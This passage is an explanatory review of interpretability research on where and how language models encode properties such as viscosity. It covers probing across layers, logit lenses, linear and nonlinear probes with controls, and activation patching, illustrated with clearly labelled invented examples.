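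That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every layer had the same true accuracy and the measurements varied at random, successive changes would correlate at −0.5, because a layer that happens to score high produces a rise and then a fall. The same layers also tended to score high in different experiments, which is better evidence. The average correlation between experiments was 0.31 in the large model but only 0.06 in the small one. Some of the experiments reused the same sentences, so they weren't fully independent.

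Both patterns were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. The stream can retain what an earlier layer added, so a fluctuation in these additions doesn't mean that the model loses a relation at one layer and recovers it at the next.

Bogdan also put about 100 words of unrelated text after the sentences and read the model's hidden state at the last word. The best layers for reading the original facts moved deeper, although the facts, such as "a church and an organ", were no more abstract than before. The depth at which a concept is readable may therefore partly depend on how far back in the text it appeared.

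### Combining information

Suppose the question about honey and water is equally likely to be which jar empties first or which empties last, and the honey is equally likely to be in the left or the right jar. Neither the honey's position nor the word "first" or "last" provides any information about the answer on its own, but together they determine it, providing one bit. Information theorists call this synergy. If two parts of a model each contained the whole answer, they would still provide only one bit together, and that bit would be redundant.

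In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat synergy as a sign of abstraction. They recorded the length of each attention head's output while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models solved school mathematics problems, then calculated the synergy and redundancy between pairs of heads over time. In Qwen3-8B, synergy dominated in layers 11 to 23, and redundancy dominated in the earlier and later layers.

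This fits the idea that middle layers combine information, but combining information isn't necessarily abstract, since even adding two digits requires combining them. The researchers also recorded only the length of each output vector, not its direction, which would distinguish viscosity from temperature.

Their damage experiments are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Skipping a middle layer greatly changed what later layers contributed, while skipping an early or late one changed it little. Lad and colleagues had found the middle layers robust and the first layer indispensable. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because predicting ordinary text requires fewer connected steps than solving a mathematics problem, but that wouldn't explain why the early layers mattered so little. Zhang and colleagues also found that removing the most synergistic heads first harmed performance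 far more than removing heads at random. They reported a performance loss of up to 400 percent, which can't be a fall in accuracy, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Where a concept is decoded and where the model computes it

Most of these studies identify the layer at which a concept is easiest to read, and it is tempting to conclude that the model computes the concept there. But the residual stream is a running total, so a later layer can make a concept easier to read by removing something else. Suppose that layer 3 writes each liquid's viscosity along one direction, where texts from recipes already have 4 extra units, and layer 6 removes those units:

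| Text | Reading after layer 3 | Reading after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Honey in an engineering manual | 5 | 5 |
| Olive oil in a recipe | 6 | 2 |
| Water in an engineering manual | 0 | 0 |

A probe along this direction orders the liquids correctly only after layer 6, although layer 3 supplied all the information about viscosity. The choice of which token to probe can cause a similar error. If the model computes the viscosity at the word "honey" and attention copies it to the end of the question several layers later, a probe at the final token will make the concept appear to form later than it did.

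The logit lens can also miss what attention contributes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. He measured the angle between each block's output and the final prediction, after converting both to vocabulary scores. Attention's output was 75° to 96° from the prediction at every layer, so very little of it showed up after unembedding. On average, the model's eventual answer did not become and remain the lens's top word until layer 9.2. For 39% of tokens, this happened only at the last layer.

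Oskin found that the late layers produced the answer mostly by writing new content, rather than by rotating existing content into view. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change between layers 8 and 11, and the hidden states became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation can't do. If a larger model works the same way, the layer at which "slow" or "honey" appears in a logit-lens readout shows when the model writes the word, but the model could have represented the viscosity several layers earlier.

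Oskin also suggests that the earlier computation is not visible in the vocabulary directions because attention averages information from different tokens, and averaging their predictions would blur them. In his experiment, turning the vectors that attention averages towards the vocabulary directions by 10° did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. Without the averaging, the two kinds of turn did almost equal damage.

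These are small models, and five of the nine he trained in the standard way were usable. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for later layers, should suffer less from the problem than the logit lens. On Anthropic's arithmetic prompt, it found the intermediate results at the same depths as activation patching did, so a concept is sometimes readable at roughly the depth where the model uses it.

To find where a model computes viscosity, researchers would have to examine what each layer adds and then delete it. In the example above, deleting layer 3's output would remove the viscosity from every later layer, while deleting layer 6's would only leave the recipe error in place. This test can still fail if another layer repeats the calculation.

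### Stages or gradual refinement

A rival account is that every layer makes a similar small improvement to the model's guess about the next word. Models' tolerance for deleted and swapped layers supports this account, since layers with overlapping functions can compensate for one another. Two findings count against it. The first layer has a special role, and what probes can read changes around the peak in intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the process "does not gradually refine representations" and that the models instead undergo a phase transition, although they say later layers may refine the prediction step by step.

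The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lad and colleagues propose that the model refines its features repeatedly within the second stage. They also treat the boundaries between stages as approximate and accept that one layer may take part in several stages. Averaging makes the dispute harder to settle, because the average over many tokens will look smooth if each token switches stages abruptly but at a different layer.

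The evidence best supports a loose order in which information about wording tends to fade in the early layers, meaning becomes easier to read towards the middle, and the last layers shift towards representing particular words. The double peak in the 70-billion-parameter Llama gives reason to doubt that abstraction increases steadily through the middle of a large model.

### Applying the order to viscosity

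None of these studies measured viscosity, density or hardness in a language model. Lad, Cheng, Skean and Oskin used general text and language tasks, so extending their results to physical properties is an analogy. Zhang and colleagues also used ARC, a set of school science questions that presumably includes some about materials, but they didn't analyse those separately. Yang and colleagues studied a physical property, shape, but in image models.

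The closest case to viscosity is Bogdan's work on features of objects such as "is edible". If viscosity behaves like those features, Llama-3.2-3b should represent the thickness of honey in layers 2 to 7, because it is a fact about one substance. Whether honey is thicker than water is a relation between two substances, so it should become readable later, in layers 8 to 12. Training probes for viscosity and for the comparison on some liquids and testing them on others would show whether viscosity becomes readable in earlier layers.

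## Do models encode how much as well as which property?

To compare honey with water, a model needs only enough information to pick the thicker liquid. Viscosity is a quantity, though, and hidden states could encode it in more or less detail. On a scale that uses the base-10 logarithm of viscosity in millipascal-seconds, water is at about 0, olive oil at 2, glycerol at 3 and a typical honey at 4. The table gives invented readings for three imaginary models:

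| What the hidden states encode | Water | Olive oil | Glycerol | Honey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the liquid is thick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The order of the liquids | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 6 |
| The amount of viscosity | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Researchers' usual scores are not equally sensitive to these differences. Spearman's rank correlation compares only orderings, so the order and amount rows both score a perfect 1. The coefficient of determination compares amounts. If yᵢ is the true value for a liquid, ŷᵢ the reading and ȳ the average true value, then

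R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

The amount row scores 1. The order row scores only 0.06, barely better than giving the average value for every liquid, which scores 0.

The amount matters most when comparing two jars of honey at different temperatures, because warming honey by ten degrees changes its true viscosity by only 0.3 to 0.5 on this scale.

### A probe for the logarithm of viscosity

The standard tool for reading an amount is a linear probe, ŷ = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights and b a constant. Ridge regression, a common way to fit the weights, minimises

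Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights, by an amount that λ sets. If the rows of H are the hidden states and y contains the true values, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy.

The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of entries, while a researcher might have data for only a hundred liquids. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights could fit all the liquids exactly, and most would give meaningless predictions for a new liquid.

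The hidden states in this example are invented and have two entries each. The viscosities are rounded values on the logarithmic scale. The probe is trained on water, olive oil and honey, then tested on glycerol. In the shuffled column, the three training values are assigned to the wrong liquids.

| Liquid | Hidden state minus average | True value | Probe, λ = 0 | Probe, λ = 2 | Shuffled value | Probe on shuffled values, λ = 0 |
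|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Olive oil | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Honey | (2, −1) | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Glycerol (held out) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | none | 0.5 |

For the true values, HᵀH has 8 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Hᵀy is (8, 0). The weights are therefore (8/(8 + λ), 0). With λ = 0 they are (1, 0), and the probe fits perfectly. With λ = 2 they shrink to (0.8, 0), which pulls the estimates towards their average, which is 2.

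Taking the logarithm of viscosity also matters. Without it, honey would be at 10,000 millipascal-seconds, olive oil at 100 and water at 1. The fit would depend almost entirely on honey, and confusing water with olive oil would barely increase the probe's error.

### Controls and held-out liquids

The probe also fits the shuffled values perfectly, with weights of (−0.5, −1). It has three adjustable numbers (two weights and a constant) and only three liquids to fit, so it could match any values. Its perfect score on the training liquids is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contain viscosity. The two probes differ on glycerol, where the one trained on the true values correctly predicts 3 and the one trained on shuffled values predicts 0.5.

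Researchers use control tasks to check a probe that predicts viscosity. They assign each liquid a random number, keep the assignment fixed and train a second probe to predict the number. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's score reflects its flexibility.

The liquids in the test set should not appear in the training set at all. If a probe trains on "Honey dripped from the spoon" and researchers test it on "She opened a jar of honey," it can detect honey in the hidden state and return the viscosity it learned for honey. It would do this equally well if honey had been assigned a random value in training. Even testing on new liquids may not be enough, because a probe trained on golden syrup could get maple syrup roughly right from the word "syrup".

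Probe results can be misleading in the same way when another property correlates with viscosity. Many familiar thick liquids are sweet, so a direction for sweetness would also rank water below honey and syrup. Testing the probe on motor oil, which is thick but not sweet, and lemonade, which is sweet but thin, would help distinguish the two properties.

Rescaling or compressing the hidden states of all the liquids together can also leak information about the test liquids into the probe's training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by fitting both steps on the training data alone. It compresses hidden states of 2,048 entries to 16 dimensions and checks that its results don't depend on that number.

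A probe may also detect a word in the prompt. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly with linear probes. But the sentence contained "above", so a probe that only detected that word would also have succeeded. They also found that opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions after they projected the hidden states onto a few dimensions, which word detection wouldn't require. Their definition of spatial knowledge covers where one object is relative to another, but not how far away it is.

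Controls and held-out liquids guard against mistakes by the probe. They don't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, which *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* calls "a separate question".

### Quantities that a linear probe misses

A poor score is ambiguous too, because the model may encode the quantity in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. They replaced the usual linear unembedding with a small neural network. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also worked.

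Their explanation is that a linear output step forces information into consistent directions. Anything that the unembedding has to extract must lie in the same subspace in every context. They write the hidden state in a context c as

h(c) = α(c) · d + η(c),

where d is a fixed direction for the feature, α(c) its strength in that context and η(c) everything else. This is a natural way to encode viscosity, with d marking the property and α how much of it a liquid has. The theorem doesn't guarantee that viscosity works this way, however. It covers features that a linear step can decode, and a model that answers "honey" may never need to decode viscosity on its own.

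Comparing linear and nonlinear probes can show whether a model encodes a quantity linearly or nonlinearly. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) makes this comparison in models that predict how simulated scenes change, not in language models. In one environment, a new training method made positions harder to recover with a linear (ridge) probe but easier to recover with a small neural network. Nonlinear probes need stricter controls because they can fit random numbers more easily.

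### Birth years, populations and elevations

The most direct evidence that language models encode amounts comes from facts about people and places. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested six numeric properties in Llama 2 13B: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places, then tried to predict its numeric answers from the hidden state at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

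They used partial least squares, which finds the few directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the target. When it is limited to one direction, that direction is Hᵀy. In the viscosity example Hᵀy is (8, 0), so partial least squares would find the same direction as ridge regression.

Heinzerling and Inui predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91 using seven of the 5,120 possible directions in the model's hidden states. R² was at least 0.79 for every other property except elevation, where it was only 0.43. The method failed when they shuffled the answers or replaced the hidden states with random vectors, so the method's flexibility alone can't explain the results. When they projected people and places not used for fitting onto the top two directions, the property values still rose visibly across the plot, though least clearly for elevation.

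The target was the model's own answer rather than the true value, which is the right choice for studying how the model produces an answer. A model whose answers about elevation were badly wrong could still have scored well, so missing facts alone don't explain the low score for elevation. The model may compute its answer at a later layer, or it may store elevation less linearly.

Heinzerling and Inui also moved hidden states along the directions they had found, to test whether a larger push gives a larger number, as an ordered scale requires. Without a push, Llama 2 correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushing along one of the directions raised the answer through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and pushing the other way lowered it to 1880. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.98.

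For the population of Zittau, a German town, the rank correlation was also 0.98, but the answer rose in very uneven steps. It was 40,000 without the edit, 1.3 billion with a push of 0.2 (where 1 is the largest), and 7.5 billion with a push of 0.5. The last two figures look like the populations of China and the world. The edit seems to have moved the answer between familiar figures instead of raising it smoothly, so the direction encodes order more reliably than amount.

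Unlike the honey question, these prompts name the property. In "What is the population of Zittau?", the word "population" even comes before the town, so the model can retrieve the population by the time it reaches "Zittau".

### Attributes that the prompt doesn't mention

Chemical elements can be used to test whether models encode properties that a prompt doesn't mention. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts about the first 50 elements, using 11 wordings for each question. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict attributes such as atomic number (the number of protons) and group (the element's column in the periodic table).

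The probes predict these attributes accurately from the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, however, the correct number for "The atomic number of Mg is" entered the top 50 tokens of a logit-lens readout only in the late layers. The model therefore seems to encode the quantity long before the word for it ranks highly in the readout.

Lei and Cooper then used prompts about atomic number to predict group, which the prompts didn't mention. This worked as well as using prompts about group in the early and middle layers, but much less well in the late layers. Even with questions about group, group was harder to predict from the late layers if the model would begin its answer with a word like "The". They suggest that the middle layers recall related facts together, while the late layers keep what is needed to predict the next word. If so, the middle layers would be the best place to look for viscosity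 in the honey question, along with honey's sweetness and colour.

But an element's identity determines its group, so a probe that recognises magnesium can return 2, its group, without the model having computed anything about groups. This would explain why the test also worked in the early layers, which Lei and Cooper believe mostly process tokens. Cross-validation guards against a probe that only recognises elements if it holds out all 11 of an element's prompts together, and not otherwise.

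One of their interventions is more convincing because it excludes the target element. The prompt was "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", with no element named. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, Lei and Cooper replaced the hidden state at the last word with one that they had calculated from the hidden states of other elements and the target's place on a chosen geometric shape. Then they compared the model's answer with the target's atomic number:

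| Shape | Correlation with the true number | Answers within 2 of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line by atomic number | 0.96 | 38% |
| Widening spiral, angle set by group | 0.90 | 72% |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | 0.15 | 10% |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 0.85 | 20% |
| Widening spiral, plain numbers without elements | 0.72 | 48% |

The shuffled line came within 2 of the true number about 10% of the time, the same as random guesses between 1 and 50 would. The true line put the elements in almost the right order but was rarely precise. The spiral was much more precise, so a single direction may not capture all the information about a quantity. It isn't clear how much of this is specific to chemistry, since the spiral also got 48% of plain numbers nearly right.

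Lei and Cooper also compared the probes' weight vectors for pairs of attributes. The vectors overlapped in the middle layers and separated in later ones. Overlap would complicate edits to viscosity. If the directions for viscosity and sweetness had a cosine of 0.5, moving a hidden state 2 units towards "thick" would also move it 1 unit towards "sweet". Some overlap is unavoidable when the attributes themselves are correlated, as atomic number and row of the periodic table are, but correlation wouldn't explain why the overlap shrinks in later layers.

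### Better estimates in writing than in hidden states

A model's written estimates of molecular properties can be much better than anything a probe recovers. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) studied two properties that chemists use to design drugs. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water, on a logarithmic scale. Topological polar surface area, or TPSA, measures how much of the molecule's surface belongs to polar atoms, mainly oxygen and nitrogen. Standard software calculates both from the molecule's structure.

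The researchers wrote each molecule in nine text formats. One of them, SMILES, represents the amino acid alanine as CC(N)C(=O)O. The researchers trained ridge probes on the hidden states at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They also prompted the model to estimate each property.

Prompting produced much higher rank correlations than the probes in every format. In the model's reasoning mode, the correlations from prompting ranged from 0.37 to 0.74 for logP and from 0.40 to 0.72 for TPSA. Raja and colleagues suggest that the model computes these properties while generating text and doesn't store them as features that a linear probe can read.

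The comparison gives prompting an advantage, however. The prompts told the model to reason step by step, so it could identify parts of the molecule in writing and add up their contributions. The probe used only a single hidden state from before any of those steps. The two methods also used different sets of molecules, with 200 fairly complex ones for prompting and 1,000 for probing. A fairer test would ask the model for an immediate answer about the same molecules, or probe its hidden states just before it writes its final number.

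The probes recovered some information, and worked best on the SMILES formats and on MolJSON, which lists every atom and bond. MolJSON appeared in 2026, after the release of Qwen3-4B, so the model can't have memorised molecules in that format. Some of the information in its hidden states must therefore come from processing the structure in the prompt.

These results suggest that a model's written answers about viscosity don't reliably show what its hidden states encode. A chatbot may estimate honey's viscosity correctly after a paragraph of reasoning even if no viscosity value could be read from its hidden states when it first processed the word "honey".

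### The energy of a spring system

Models can also be tested on quantities they could not have memorised. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-14B to forecast the motion of three masses that slide along a line, joined by two springs. In the prompt, they told the model what kind of system it was and listed the three positions at each time step, to three decimal places. They left out the masses, the stiffness of the springs, the speeds and the energy, all of which vary from one simulated system to the next.

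The energy of the system is

E = Σ ½mᵢvᵢ² + Σ ½kⱼ(lⱼ − dⱼ)²,

where mᵢ and vᵢ are the mass and speed of each block, kⱼ is the stiffness of each spring, lⱼ its natural length and dⱼ its current length. The first sum is the kinetic energy T and the second is the potential energy V. As the blocks swing back and forth, energy passes between the two, while the total E stays constant.

The model received between 32 and 512 past steps and predicted the third block's position for the next 32. The researchers supplied the true positions of the other two blocks throughout. Longer histories improved the forecasts of both position and speed. With short histories, the model often reproduced only the rough shape of the oscillation.

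Song and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before each prediction. At 11 of the model's 40 layers, they calculated how strongly each of the hidden state's 5,120 entries correlated with various quantities, and reported the strongest correlations. The correlations for T, V and their difference T − V, called the Lagrangian, were weak in the early layers, rose towards the middle and then levelled off or fell slightly. They also grew gradually as the history got longer. The Lagrangian had the strongest correlations of all.

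The peak near mid-depth also appeared with two and four blocks. Smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, had the peak too, but it was lower. Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 had different profiles, so the pattern may be specific to the Qwen family.

Song and colleagues used two controls. First, they replaced the energy with random numbers of a similar size, and the strong correlations disappeared. Second, they compared 20 trajectories on which the model's forecasts failed badly with 20 on which they succeeded, out of 500 in total. T, V and T − V correlated more strongly with the hidden states in successful runs. The third block's position, which is one of the numbers in the prompt, correlated more strongly in failed runs.

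### What the correlations can't show

The positions alone don't determine the energy. Doubling all the masses and the stiffness of both springs would double the energy without changing the motion. So the hidden states can at best track something related to energy, such as how vigorously the blocks move. This would still correlate with energy, because the simulator draws the masses and stiffnesses from limited ranges.

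Total energy also raises a statistical problem. It is constant within each trajectory, so 20 trajectories provide only 20 different values, however many steps the researchers record. If the 5,120 entries were independent noise that was also constant within each trajectory, the best of them would correlate with energy at more than 0.7 by chance. If the noise were redrawn at each of the 640 steps, the best correlation would be only about 0.15. A fair control would therefore assign each trajectory one random number and keep it fixed across steps. T and V are less vulnerable to this problem because they change from step to step, so the evidence for them is stronger than for E.

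The failed runs are an imperfect control because, in most of them, the model's predictions collapsed to an almost constant position. These flat predictions then became part of the model's input history, so its hidden states had less motion to represent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other kinds of failure, such as forecasts with the right rhythm but the wrong timing.

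### Separating energy from displacement

An entry that correlates with energy might still play no part in the forecast. To investigate this, the researchers calculated an attribution score for each entry hⱼ of the hidden state:

Aⱼ = (∂S / ∂hⱼ) · hⱼ,

where S is the log-probability of the digits that the model wrote for the third block's position. If an entry has a value of 2 and S rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in it, its attribution is 0.6. This estimates how much S depends on the entry, on the assumption that the effect stays proportional.

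They sorted the entries by their correlation with a quantity, divided them into groups and tested whether groups with higher correlations also had larger attributions. To do this, they used the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of groups. For three invented groups with correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and attributions of 1, 2 and 4, the slopes are 5, 10 and 7.5, so the median is 7.5.

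In successful runs, the slopes for the energy quantities were positive and largest in the middle layers, while those for the third block's position and speed were generally near zero. Song and colleagues conclude that the forecast uses the energy-related entries and that the position entries mostly reflect the numbers in the prompt. This difference is the paper's best evidence against simple copying, because copied numbers should produce the same pattern for position as for energy.

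In failed runs the slopes were near zero for every quantity, but this may have a trivial cause. When a model assigns a digit a probability near 1, small changes to the hidden state hardly affect that digit's log-probability. A model that repeats nearly the same position at every step probably assigns its digits probabilities near 1, so all its attributions would be small regardless of what its hidden states represent.

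Attribution also can't show which information in an entry matters. An entry that correlates with energy might also track the size of the oscillation, and the forecast might depend only on the size. Song and colleagues didn't steer the model because they thought it was unclear how to build a steering direction for a continuous physical quantity. Heinzerling and Inui's edits to birth years suggest one way to do it. A push towards higher energy should make the predicted oscillations larger, and a stronger push should make them larger still.

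### Stored and inferred quantities

A model could have stored the viscosity of honey during training, but it has to infer the energy of an unfamiliar spring system from the prompt. The evidence is better for stored quantities than for inferred ones. Heinzerling and Inui used 1,000 examples of each property, their controls failed as expected, and their edits changed the model's answers. For inferred quantities in a language model, the main evidence is correlations and attributions from 20 successful forecasts. The evidence for inferred quantities is stronger outside language models. Liu and colleagues trained a small transformer on orbits, and a linear readout recovered force from it almost perfectly when its input was limited to two positions.

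None of the stored quantities is a material property like viscosity, and there don't seem to be any published probes for density, hardness or melting point in a language model. Writers give people's birth years as exact numbers but usually describe viscosity with words such as "runny", so a model may have a precise scale for birth years and only a rough one for viscosity. The grounding argument also implies weaker scales for properties that people learn by touch.

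To compare a cold jar of honey with a warm one, the model would have to adjust a stored viscosity for the temperature in the prompt.

The two invented liquids, velm and dosk, could connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would train a probe on the names of real liquids and then apply it to descriptions of beads sinking through the invented ones. By Stokes's law, the probe should read about 3.2 for velm on the logarithmic scale. For dosk, it should read 1.3 if the plastic bead takes ten seconds to sink, 2.1 if it takes a minute and 3.9 if it takes an hour. Readings close to these values would mean that the model places inferred viscosities on the same scale as its stored ones. If the probe worked for real liquids but gave the same reading for dosk at all three sinking times, its scale would probably depend on the liquids' names.

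## Does the answer depend on the encoded property?

Even if a probe read the right viscosity for dosk at all three sinking times, the model might not use that value to answer. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes. Activation patching is the standard way to do this. Its advantage is that the replacement is a hidden state the model produced on another prompt.

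### Three runs and one replacement

Here are two invented prompts that differ in one word:

- Base prompt: "Compared with olive oil, water pours more"
- Source prompt: "Compared with olive oil, honey pours more"

The model should continue the base prompt with "quickly" and the source prompt with "slowly". Researchers run the source prompt and save its hidden states, then run the base prompt to record the model's normal answer. They then run the base prompt again, but at one layer and one token position they replace the hidden state with the one saved from the same layer and position in the source run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

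Let D be the model's score for "slowly" minus its score for "quickly", before softmax. The share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch recovers is

R = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base).

Suppose that D is −3 for the water prompt and 5 for the honey prompt. If a patch raises D from −3 to 3, it recovers 6/8, or 75%. Researchers usually repeat the test at many layers and positions, which might give these invented results:

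| Position patched | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the liquid | D = 5.0, R = 100% | D = 3.0, R = 75% | D = −2.6, R = 5% |
| Last word, "more" | D = −3.0, R = 0% | D = −1.4, R = 20% | D = 4.6, R = 95% |

The 100% at layer 5 means very little, because replacing the state at "water" so early is almost the same as typing "honey". The 95% at layer 30 isn't very informative either, since by then the state at the last word may encode only that the next word is "slowly". Between those layers, attention has moved information from the liquid's name to the end of the prompt, but we don't yet know whether that information is the liquid's viscosity.

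Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer score differences like D to probabilities, which exaggerate effects near a threshold. If the two words are the only candidates, adding 2 to D raises the probability of "slowly" from 0.2% to 1.8% when D starts at −6, but from 27% to 73% when it starts at −1. Score differences can also mislead. A patch that damages the model so that both words score the same moves D from −3 to 0, which appears to recover 38% of the difference even though the patch transfers nothing about honey. Looking at each word's score separately reveals this error.

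### Restoring an answer and breaking one

A patch can restore the correct answer in a run that would otherwise be wrong, or break the answer in a run that would otherwise be right. Restoring tests whether the patched state is sufficient for the answer, and breaking tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

The honey question could easily produce both kinds of mismatch. To answer correctly, the model needs to know which liquid is thicker and whether the question is about the first jar to empty or the last. Breaking either piece of information in a normal run would destroy the answer, but if a corrupted run has lost both, restoring only one won't bring the answer back. Suppose instead that the model has two independent routes to "honey", one through viscosity and one through a memorised link between "honey" and "slow". Breaking the viscosity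 route doesn't change the answer, because the memorised link still works, but restoring either route in a corrupted run is enough to recover it. So if researchers erase viscosity and the model still answers "honey", it may nevertheless have been using viscosity before the erasure.

### Prompts that differ only in viscosity

The hidden state at "honey" presumably also contains sweetness, colour, stickiness and the word "honey" itself. A patch that copies the whole state transfers all of these. Later layers could apply the memorised link, and the experiment would succeed even without any representation of viscosity.

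Patching can locate different parts of a model depending on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. Patching between prompts with "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part that selects which fact to recall.

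Cold honey and warm honey are a better pair than honey and water, because the liquid stays the same. But the patch also carries "cold", and "cold honey is slow" may be a memorised phrase. The invented liquids allow a stricter comparison. Velm's viscosity is about 1.5 Pa·s, and the model has to say which liquid is thicker after reading how a plastic bead sinks through dosk:

| Prompt | Time to sink | Bead's density (water = 1) | Viscosity of dosk | Thicker liquid |
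|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 minute | 1.1 | 0.13 Pa·s | velm |
| Source with a thicker dosk | 1 hour | 1.1 | 7.8 Pa·s | dosk |
| Control source | 1 hour | 1.0017 | 0.13 Pa·s | velm |

By Stokes's law, viscosity is proportional to the sinking time multiplied by the bead's excess density over the liquid. In the control, the time is 60 times as long and the excess density is one-sixtieth as large, so the viscosity doesn't change. Researchers would patch the state at the full stop after the description of dosk. If both sources push the answer towards "dosk", the patch probably carries "hour". If only the source in which dosk is thicker does so, the state contains something that depends on time and density together, as viscosity does. The test works only if the model answers all three prompts correctly without writing anything first, and many models might not.

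### Recalling two facts in one pass

Much related work studies two-hop questions, which require two facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The answer is Lula, but the question doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder. He is the intermediate concept, as viscosity would be for the jars.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested 45,595 such prompts, with 52 combinations of facts, on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the first step, they took a logit-lens reading at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and compared it with the reading for a different song or relation. The score for the start of Stevie Wonder's name was higher for the correct description about 70% of the time. When they then edited the hidden state to raise that score, the model's output moved closer to its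 output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases. The researchers compare this with 25%, the rate expected if each test were a coin toss. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 70% and 60% would both succeed 42% of the time, so the joint figure adds little evidence that the steps are connected. Results also varied widely across fact combinations, and for up to 23% of them, both tests succeeded on more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

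In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the depth in the model at which each step happens, starting from 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes, a method that lets a model describe its own hidden states. Researchers insert a state at the placeholder that ends a second prompt, after a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). If the state from the word "Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, that state presumably already contained information about him, because the second prompt mentions neither Lennon nor the song.

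These are some of the results for questions the models answered correctly. The numbers are the average first layer at which each name could be decoded, with the share of cases in which decoding worked at all:

| Model | Layers | John Lennon, at "Imagine" | Yoko Ono, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) |
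| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 13.5 (77%) |

The intermediate concept appears before the answer, on average, in all four models, as expected if models work out the property first. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, so a gap as small as the one in Llama 3 70B doesn't establish the order within any single question. The researchers also stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" across seven layers at a time. With this test and two kinds of readout, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correct answers, but a positive result from any one of the three methods was enough to count.

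Patchscopes would have to be used carefully to study viscosity. A state taken from "honey" would probably yield a description of honey. Researchers could instead prompt for the attribute, as *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) did to obtain a country's largest city. But a prompt about thickness might make the model infer the thickness from honey's identity, even if it had not done so in the original run.

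### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's best-known example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it, using features, which are learned units that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". More importantly, when the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", according to a review of the paper.

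*ADAG* (2026) repeats the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with automatically labelled groups of components in place of hand-picked features. Steering one group at a time gave these probabilities:

| Group steered | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 53%, Oklahoma 22%, Atlanta 12% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93%, Oklahoma 3% |
| "Western state capitals" | Austin 97%, Texas 1% |

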